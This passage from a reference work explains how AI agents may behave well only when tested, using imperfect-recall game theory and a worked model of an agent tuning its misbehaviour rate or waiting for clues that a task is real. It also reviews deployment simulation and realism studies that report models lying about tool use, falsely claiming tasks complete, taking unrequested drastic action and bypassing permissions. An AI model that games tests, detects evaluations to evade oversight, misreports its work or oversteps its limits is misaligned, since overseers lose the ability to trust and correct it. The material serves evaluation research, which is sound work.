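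Saved answers could help fill some of the gaps. With the old weights and enough old answers, an investigator could estimate the temperature that best fits the answers, as API-TAIL's auditor does, and check whether the restored model still assigns any of them unusually low probability. But that fit is designed to absorb the combined effects of temperature and unknown instructions and penalties, so she could not use it to learn what a lost system prompt had said.

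## A test the agent cannot tell from the real task

A tester can have the right weights, software and settings and still reach the wrong conclusion, because some agents behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists this case among several others. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them later, when a firmware update took effect months after it was installed. Such deception can also arise without anyone intending it. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to weed out fast replicators by checking the replication rate in particular episodes. The population evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the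 others.

A tester can try to prevent this by making the test and the real task look the same, so that the agent has to act without knowing which one it faces. The woman in front of Newcomb's boxes is in the same position if she may be the predictor's simulation. Game theorists studied this kind of choice long before anyone tested language models.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

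An agent that cannot tell which of several decision points it has reached has *imperfect recall*. Game theorists also use the term for other kinds of forgetting, and call this kind *absentmindedness*. The driver can't follow the plan "continue at the first junction and exit at the second" because he doesn't know which junction he is at, so he must use the same policy at both. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1.

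He can do better by tossing a coin at each junction. He then exits too early half the time, gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. The best policy is to exit with probability 1/3, which averages 4/3. Randomising helps only because he may face the same choice twice on one journey. Isbell proved in 1957 that an agent who never faces the same choice twice can always do at least as well without randomising.

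Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in how the driver reasons once he is on the road. If he exits with probability 1/3 at each junction, he reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so when he arrives at a junction he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he then uses that belief to choose a new exit probability for the whole journey, the best value is 2/3. He wants to double his exit probability even though he has learned nothing that he did not expect in the bar.

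*The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) replies that his considerations in the bar and on the road do differ, but without any inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues for describing such problems so that no two decision points on one path count as the same. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only his present move and takes his policy at the other junction as given. Exiting now is then worth

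0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

If he continues from the first junction, he can expect 2 on average from the second, so continuing now is worth

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. An evidential reasoner can also keep to the plan if he assumes that reaching a junction tells him nothing new, since he was certain to reach one.

A tester can easily put an AI system in the driver's position. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) points out that the tester can run many copies of the system, or reset it to the same starting state after each run. Nothing in its context then shows how many runs came before. The copies resemble an organisation whose members act at different times on the same instructions, since no copy has actually forgotten anything. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss this as another reading of imperfect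 recall.

### Nine tests and one release

Suppose a company tests an AI clerk n times by ordering it to delete audited records. It releases the clerk only if it refuses every time, and after release the clerk faces one real order. The clerk gains 1 if it misbehaves after release and nothing otherwise. It cannot tell the tests from the real order, so it misbehaves with the same probability p each time. (The arithmetic here and under the next heading is this reference's own, on a stylised model. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues derive equivalent formulas for the cases without clues.)

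To gain anything, the clerk has to pass n tests and then misbehave, so its expected gain is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

A higher p makes it more likely to misbehave once released but less likely to be released at all. The slope of this expression is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − (n + 1)p], which is zero when

p = 1/(n + 1)

The clerk misbehaves 50% of the time with one test, 10% with nine tests and 1% with 99. Its chance of passing every test falls much less, from 50% to 39% to 37%. More tests therefore hardly help the company catch this clerk, but they make it misbehave less often if it passes.

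Now suppose the clerk also gets some value c from behaving well after release, perhaps because it likes most of the work. Its expected gain becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ × [p + (1 − p)c]

and the best p is

1 − n/((n + 1)(1 − c))

This falls to zero when c reaches 1/(n + 1). With nine tests, a clerk behaves well throughout if it values good work at a tenth of what it would gain from misbehaving. With 99 tests, a hundredth is enough. The possibility of a test gives the clerk an ordinary reason to behave well, and its behaviour in the tests is sound evidence of what it will do afterwards, because it follows the same policy in both.

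Chen and colleagues concentrate on a harder case, an agent that would rather stay unreleased than behave well after release. If c is −0.5 and there are nine tests, the clerk misbehaves 40% of the time under the formula, so it passes all nine tests only 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that the tester can bring the probability of catching such an agent as close to 1 as she likes by adding tests.

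A tester may also prefer a partly reliable agent to none. Suppose that, after release, the agent gains 4 from misbehaving and loses 1 from behaving well. It will accept release if it has to behave well at most 80% of the time. If the tester runs very many tests and releases any agent that behaves well in at least 79% of them, this agent will behave well slightly more than 79% of the time, both before and after release. But she must commit to the rule. Once she is sure that the agent behaves well that often, she would want to release it whatever the tests show, and an agent that expected this would have no reason to behave well.

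According to Chen and colleagues, a tester can leave the agent's memory alone and draw the number of tests at random only if she can commit in advance to releasing the agent after that many tests. If there can be at most ten tests, an agent that remembers ten knows that the eleventh task is real, and a misaligned one will misbehave. A tester who suspects misalignment would foresee this and refuse to release the agent after ten tests. The same reasoning then applies to the tenth task, and so on back to the first, which makes the tests useless to her. If the agent has imperfect recall, she can catch misaligned agents without committing in advance.

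Chen and colleagues mention that an agent may risk more if it expects the developer to replace it, once it fails, with another agent that has similar aims. Their calculation leaves this out.

### Clues that give away the test

Suppose now that the clerk recognises each test with probability q, perhaps from a clock that starts at zero, and never mistakes the real task for a test. It behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it misbehaves with probability p when it sees no such clue. Its expected gain is

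p × [1 − (1 − q)p]ⁿ

and the best p is

1/((n + 1)(1 − q))

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With nine tests, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recognising a test (q) | Misbehaves in a given test | Passes all nine tests | Misbehaves on the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 39% | 100% |

The tester sees the same pattern of results in all three cases, although the released clerk is ten times as likely to misbehave in the third case as in the first. She can make up for the clues by running more tests, as long as the clerk fails to recognise some of them. To bring misbehaviour on the real task back to 10%, she needs 19 tests if the clerk recognises half of them and 99 if it recognises nine in ten. She can also put the clue into real tasks. If real clocks start at zero as often as test clocks do, the clerk can't use the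 clue to tell tests from real tasks, and it again misbehaves 10% of the time.

Clues that a task is real are worse for the tester. Suppose nothing distinguishes the tests, but the clerk recognises the real task with probability d. It can misbehave safely whenever it does, so its expected gain is

(1 − p)ⁿ × [d + (1 − d)p]

This is the formula for the clerk that likes its work, with d in place of c. With nine tests, a 10% chance of recognising the real task is enough for the clerk to behave perfectly in every test and wait until it is sure the task is real. Both clerks pass every test, so more tests cannot show which one will go on behaving well and which will misbehave once it is sure. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues describe the clerk that misbehaves as waiting for a "green flag", and they also conclude that its tests are entirely uninformative.

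Chen and colleagues prove that if every clue the agent might see in the real task also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test, enough tests will catch an agent that dislikes behaving well, however informative the clues are. This suggests that the tester can leave some differences between the test and the real task, as long as no clue appears only in the real one.

### What a safety argument has to assume

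Developers increasingly support a release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues examine one for an imaginary coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. Before testing, the company considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and will then use the assistant 10,000 times.

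A naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves in a fixed 1% of tasks. If an assistant passes all 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned then falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant might instead choose its rate to gain as much as possible from release. If it gains nothing from good work, it misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it introduces about ten vulnerabilities in use. Under this assumption, the same clean record only lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

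A safety case of this kind therefore has to state whether the system may adapt its behaviour to the tests, whether it can act differently in testing and in use, and how reliably the evaluators can recognise misbehaviour. If the assistant can do harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake, it can pass the tests without ever behaving well, and a perfect record shows only that it avoided harm the evaluators would notice. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues want developers to assume that a system may adapt unless they have compelling evidence against it. That evidence has to rule out adaptation through selection as well as through reasoning, because the digital organisms adapted without thinking. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar assumption, citing documented cases in which models behaved differently when they detected a test.

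Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues warn against concluding from the result for indistinguishable tests that enough testing can reduce the harm to almost nothing, because one unmistakable sign of the real task or one undetectable kind of harm would invalidate the calculation. Such tests also suit some work better than others. Chen and colleagues note that evaluators can easily check a proof of a mathematical conjecture but may struggle to simulate or judge a plan that takes years to carry out, and such plans may be among the most valuable things an AI could produce.

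### Finding the best policy

An agent with one kind of decision only has to find the best value of p. A more realistic agent faces several kinds of test, as when a company tests a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and off the road. The agent may behave perfectly in one setting so that it can misbehave in another after release. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to compute the best policy for such problems. The task is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

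They ran several methods on 61 problems, including tests in simulation. A commercial program that guarantees the best answer finished only 28% of them, and failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 positions. The other methods improve a policy in small steps and may stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The most successful family was *regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. One version reached a stable answer in 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent.

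Tewolde and colleagues give a small example in which a step-by-step method can get stuck. A tester runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5. The agent gets 10 for misbehaving after release, 1 for behaving well and 0 if it fails a test. It does best by behaving well about 55% of the time, for an average of 2.43. If it always misbehaves, it averages 2, because it faces no test one time in five. Behaving well very occasionally is slightly worse than always misbehaving, so a method that starts there and takes only small steps never finds the better policy. However, in the eight simulation problems among the paper's main results, all the step-by-step methods shown reached the same value.

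None of this shows how a language model would behave, since it may not calculate a policy at all. But an agent that stopped at the worse policy in the example would be easier to catch, because it would fail its first test. The formulas for the best p describe an agent that gets as much as possible out of the test, and the agent being tested may not do that.

Some results on imperfect recall don't apply to tests like these. For instance, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many moves have gone by, but the absent-minded driver doesn't know this.

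### Simulations inside simulations

Uncertainty about which run they are in can also help two agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Kovarik and colleagues, a single simulation did not help the two players. Only the real pair had a simulation to watch, so they knew they were real.

*Recursive joint simulation* removes that clue by letting the simulated agents watch a simulation too, whose agents may watch another, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The deepest pair acts first. The pair above sees what they did and acts next, and this continues up to the real pair, which sees everything before it chooses. Agents at every level care only about the payoffs, which depend only on the real pair's moves.

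An agent that is about to act can count the simulations below it, but it cannot tell how many levels are above. With a 1% chance of refusal, it is real with probability 1%. Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in the simulations, in which case they defect. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier, cooperating is worth 3. An agent that defects gets 4 if it is real. If it is simulated, every pair above sees the defection and defects too, so the real payoff is 1. On average, defecting is worth

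0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03

Both agents therefore do better by cooperating. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium even if the device refuses two times out of three.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game over and over without knowing which round will be the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Any pair of policies earns the same on average as in an endlessly repeated game where each round counts 1% less than the one before. The agents can therefore sustain every outcome that patient players can sustain in a repeated game, including unfair ones. For example, one agent could insist on exploiting the other whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device mainly when everyone gains, because each person would have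 to choose to hand the decision to a program the device can run.

A known limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device can run at most five, a pair that sees five knows it is real and defects. A pair that sees four then cannot improve what happens above it, so it defects too, and so on down to the deepest pair. An uncertain limit avoids this, for example if a person has to pull a lever for every simulation and may lose patience at any time.

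The puzzle about what the driver should believe on the road hardly arises here, because an agent that has to act knows how many simulations are below it, and that number occurs only once in the chain.

### Whether any simulation is good enough

All these results require an agent that cannot reliably tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues argue that such an agent is possible, because an AI runs on a computer in either case and its input can in principle be identical. Some people disagree, for instance because they think a simulated mind would not be conscious and a conscious agent would notice the difference. But even if a conscious, human-level AI could always tell, developers routinely test simpler programs that cannot.

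An AI's doubt about whether it is simulated is also more ordinary than a human's. Someone who discovered that the universe was a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world. But an AI may know exactly how its developer works, including that there are nine tests and one release, and be unsure only which of the ten runs it is in.

Kovarik and colleagues take the practical difficulty more seriously, because a capable agent might be able to run an experiment that exposes the simulation. They suggest asking, for each task, whether there is an agent advanced enough to do the task but simple enough to be put in a simulation of it that the agent cannot tell from the real one.

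For a very capable AI, there might be no important task that a developer could imitate with a test the AI couldn't tell from the real thing. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the danger from superhuman AI, argues that such a system would know with great confidence when it had reached the real world. The real world contains a plausible account of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people and firms might make a billion trades in response within a day. The developer could fake a billion stupid trades, but could hardly fake a billion intelligent responses to a superhuman move.

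An AI could make tests uninformative without seeing through every one of them. It could behave well until it found a clue that the task was real, one that no developer could have faked. This argument is strong for a system with broad access to the world and the ability to study it. It is weaker for an AI clerk that reads and writes files in one office and never sees how the market responds to anything. A developer can preserve this limit by restricting the real work to what the tests can reproduce, but then gives up whatever the AI could have done with more freedom.

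If Anyone Builds It adds that even an AI that was still unsure whether it was in a simulation would have no particular reason to think its simulators want it to treat humans well. This is a good reply to the plan the page criticises, which is to restrain a powerful AI by leaving it unsure whether its world is inside a simulation. The argument is weaker against ordinary tests, because an AI that knows about them also knows what the testers want and that they decide whether to release it.

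Nobody knows whether tests will become easier or harder for agents to detect as AI improves. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues point out that more capable systems will help developers build realistic tests but will also be better at telling those tests from reality. They call for experiments to find out which ability grows faster.

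## Forecasting a model's behaviour before its release

A developer can make a test more realistic by building it from real work. OpenAI does this with *deployment simulation*, in which an unreleased model continues conversations that people have already had with the previous model. Williams and colleagues described the method in June 2026 and checked its forecasts against what the models did after release.

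### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a tax form, got an answer, and then asked a second question. The simulation keeps the conversation through the second question and deletes GPT-5.2's reply to it and everything after. The unreleased GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply. The researchers pick these cutoff points at random from recent traffic, so common and strange requests each come up about as often as they do in the live product.

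The simulation stops after one reply. The user's next message would depend on that reply, so a longer simulation would have to generate the user's messages too. In early trials, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers write fixed grading instructions for each kind on the list, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies them to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare this share with the forecast. This comparison cannot reveal a fault in the grader. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both shares are half what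 they should be.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 are kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The main forecasts therefore apply to ordinary chat and would not cover an agent that works through an office's files.

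### What the researchers fixed in advance

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public archive on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered revised forecasts. They kept the categories, measurement period and scoring rule from the first registration. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April, so they revised the forecasts without knowing the results. However, the revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and informing that decision is the purpose of the method.

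The results for the earlier models are retrospective, since the researchers simulated those releases after the models were already in use.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a baseline of some of OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation forecast the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the baseline in 54%.

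These percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the baseline. The cases come from three releases, and only four belong to the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the baseline forecast no change and was counted wrong each time. Without those three cases, the simulation still does better, with nine of ten right to the baseline's seven, but ten is a small sample. The baseline also exists for only nine of the 20 categories, while the simulation covers all of them and got the direction of the larger changes right 84% of the time.

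The size of a rate is harder to forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
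|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless questions instead of work | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rates for GPT-5.2 can also serve as a forecast, namely that nothing will change. The study's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast, and the results did not support it. The researchers scored a forecast p for each category as

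−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of real replies and K the number the grader flagged. The score is lower the less surprising the real count is, given the forecast. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. It lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking than it gained on lying about tools.

The simulation's forecast came closer to the released model's rates than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

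The simulation scored better than the estimates from OpenAI's existing tests in six of nine categories. But the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation.

The simulation can still give useful warnings. It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, whereas someone who had only the old rates would have expected no change. The absence of a warning is much less informative. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases. The audit, run afterwards on a simulated GPT-5.1, would have found it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast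 that the behaviour would almost disappear, and the real rate was about 21 times the forecast.

### Where the errors came from

To separate errors of the environment from errors of the conversations, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again on GPT-5.4's own conversations, which gives three rates for each category:

- A, simulated, on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- B, simulated, on GPT-5.4's own conversations
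- C, the real rate.

The error of the forecast is then the product of two ratios, the first due to the conversations and the second to the environment:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The two ratios can cancel out. If the old conversations make a misbehaviour look twice as common and the environment makes it look half as common, the forecast is right by luck. The researchers found that one error sometimes raised the forecast while the other lowered it.

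The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since changed this.

Using old conversations caused less error, but people probably used these models in much the same way. A model with a new kind of tool would be harder to forecast, because no old conversation contains a request to use it. Rates also changed while a single model was in service, and for the median category they varied more during that time than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers used long stretches of old traffic and now think the most recent weeks would probably have worked better.

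In the system card released with GPT-5.5, OpenAI extrapolated rates of forbidden content from conversations with GPT-5.4. These rates are for the model without the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the real rates to be lower.

### Rare decisions

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it never misbehaves in N conversations is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Np). That chance falls to 5% when Np is about 3. This gives what statisticians call the *rule of three*: if an event never occurs in N trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/N.

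Suppose 200,000 simulated conversations contain no disastrous replies. The real rate may still be as high as 1 in 67,000, so a service that answers ten million messages a day could give up to 150 disastrous replies a day. To show that the rate is below one in ten million conversations, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a disastrous reply. If the true rate is exactly one in ten million, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

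The rule is an approximation for large samples. It would put the limit at 50% after six trials, but *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* gives the more exact figure of 39%.

Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard than the rule of three for claiming that GPT-5.4 had brought no new kind of misalignment. They audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new behaviour. For a sample of that size, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 233,000, but their detection threshold was 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times as high. They relied on the audit to find a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new behaviours. This leaves a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten appearances for each behaviour, which requires about 20 expected cases in the sample.

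The calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common. The threshold also applies to the audit of real traffic after release. The simulations were smaller, and OpenAI does not expect them to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no case.

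One remedy is to sample dangerous conversations more heavily and adjust the estimated rates afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations about poisons and in no others, and these conversations make up a thousandth of the traffic. The overall failure rate is one in ten million, but a sample of 100,000 conversations about poisons would contain about ten cases. Williams and colleagues propose this approach for future versions. It works only if the developer already knows roughly which conversations are dangerous, and no sample helps with the clerk described in the previous section, which waits for proof that its task is real.

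### A rate and a single decision

The forecast rate of help with violent wrongdoing, 15.9 per 100,000, matched the real rate, but it could not be used to identify the conversations in which GPT-5.4 would give such help. Even the most common misbehaviour in the table occurred in only 322 of 100,000 replies, so someone could have predicted honest behaviour every time and been right 99.7% of the time without knowing anything about the model.

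An average also does not show how the misbehaviour is spread across requests. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may mean that the model lies once in a thousand attempts at any request, or that it always lies in response to one request in a thousand and never to the others. One can foresee an individual lie only in the second case, where giving the same request to a copy of the model predicts it with near certainty. Deployment simulation draws one reply per conversation, so it gives the same count in both cases. Telling them apart would require many replies to the same message.

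A developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of people needs to know how often a behaviour will occur, while a manager about to order a model to delete records needs to know how likely the behaviour is in response to that particular order.

### Convincing surroundings

Chat is comparatively easy to simulate because the reply depends on little besides the text. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and servers that have changed since the original session. The developer cannot run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might do the damage that the simulation is meant to forecast.

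Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4, and a second model played the tools. The second model could consult:

- the original session, so that a repeated command got its original answer, including any chance failure of a service
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where commands could actually run
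- a database of earlier tool calls and the replies to them
- network services, in a form that allowed reading but no changes.

To test realism, a judge model based on GPT-5.4 receives a real transcript and a simulated one and has to pick the real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the simulated one, so at 50% the judge does no better than guessing. The four aids raised the rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. When GPT-5.4 stood in for itself, its rates of misalignment in the simulation were also close to those in the real sessions. However, a more capable judge might have found differences that this one missed.

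Many tests of sabotage or deception have no real sessions to start from, so testers have to invent the scenarios. They often use Petri, an open-source program in which an *auditor* model plays both the user and the tools. An auditor without much guidance may supply suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. For UK AISI's sabotage test, published in April 2026, Souly and colleagues therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to its model, and copied Claude Code's tools and context management into a modified Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the two versions, it judged those from the original Petri more test-like 74% of the time.

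The surrounding software can also change what the model does. In some of the institute's scenarios, the model worked without a user, and the software sent a reminder whenever it stopped before reporting its task complete. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often reported completion without attempting the work, but sometimes reconsidered and did it after two or three reminders. A simulation without reminders would therefore overstate how often these models refuse in a product that sends reminders.

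Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, run the tested model inside the real software of Claude Code or a rival product. The auditor drafts four versions of each move, a copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises each one twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. For the win rate, the tested model itself judges a whole invented session against an unrelated real one.

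By this measure, revision raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Opus 4.8. In coding scenarios, using the real software raised it from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two techniques gave the highest win rate for every model. The scenarios are dramatic, which is part of the problem, so the researchers also tried ordinary tasks, each starting with the first message of a real coding session. The best single technique still stayed below 20% for these two models. In a similar check, Souly and colleagues had found that older models performed close to chance. The newer models' skill may explain only part of this difference, because the transcripts and software also differed.

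Greater realism changed how the models misbehaved. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5's worst conduct was mostly drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator when it had evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a human. When the more realistic versions gave it someone to contact, it raised the matter internally. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was stated openly but often went along when the harm was part of routine work. A forecast based on the original scenarios would therefore have overstated the risk of drastic action by GPT-5.5 and missed Sonnet 4.6's willingness to go along with harm in routine work. The revisions also moved some scenarios away from their original purpose, especially for GPT-5.5, but its behaviour still improved in the scenarios that kept that purpose.

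A tester can also begin with a real session and invent only the ending. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut public coding sessions at a natural break and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file when the model's own fails. A judge compared the results with other real sessions. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, the untouched originals 43%, and sessions invented from scratch 29%. Because even real sessions scored below 50% here, win rates from different studies cannot be compared directly. The comparison also used only ten source sessions, and the judge read each continued session's real beginning along with its invented ending.

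Because the auditor steers towards a temptation, these tests do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are better for comparing models. For example, when a project's instructions forbade bypassing file permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

### Whether the model notices

Deployment simulation gives a model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, which it identified by features such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

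The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test, which appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. Reasoning about how it was being overseen, which they call *metagaming*, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

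Close agreement is unsurprising because nearly all the text in a simulated conversation is real. This check was also easier than a true forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and might detect that the earlier replies are not in its style. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is somewhat reassuring, since 2.7 of 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of 100,000 real ones contained remarks about being tested.

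Invented scenarios did worse at passing for real use. In the UK AISI study, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 snapshot, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never raised it, but the institute could not see its reasoning. Lim and Neo's continued sessions did much better. A scan of 900 found five in which the model was unsure whether its situation was real and none in which it claimed to be in a test. The same scan flagged one of 100 untouched sessions.

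A simulation that convinces one model may not convince its successor. In the simulated habitat of *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, agents noticed that the equipment read zero on the first watch and that the crew had placeholder names. One recognised the simulator from its sensor names. After the experimenters fixed these flaws, they found references to a simulation in Grok 4.6's early reasoning in 8% of the episodes where that reasoning was recorded. For Grok 4.7 the figure was 75%, though its written reports gave no sign that it suspected a simulation.

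OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* likewise warns that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In a study it describes, models that often reasoned about oversight behaved differently in tests and in real use. Those that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test can help rank models even when the rates it measures differ from those in real use.

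### What outsiders can do

Only a developer has recent private conversations with its own models. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. For a given misbehaviour, the WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

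Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested the idea on five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They point out that, by the rule of three, a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the old conversations at roughly its real rate. But errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tool use as in the others. WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

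Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which cannot share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check the replies for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri's invented scenarios, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree so closely. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect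 everyday faults such as overconfidence. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.

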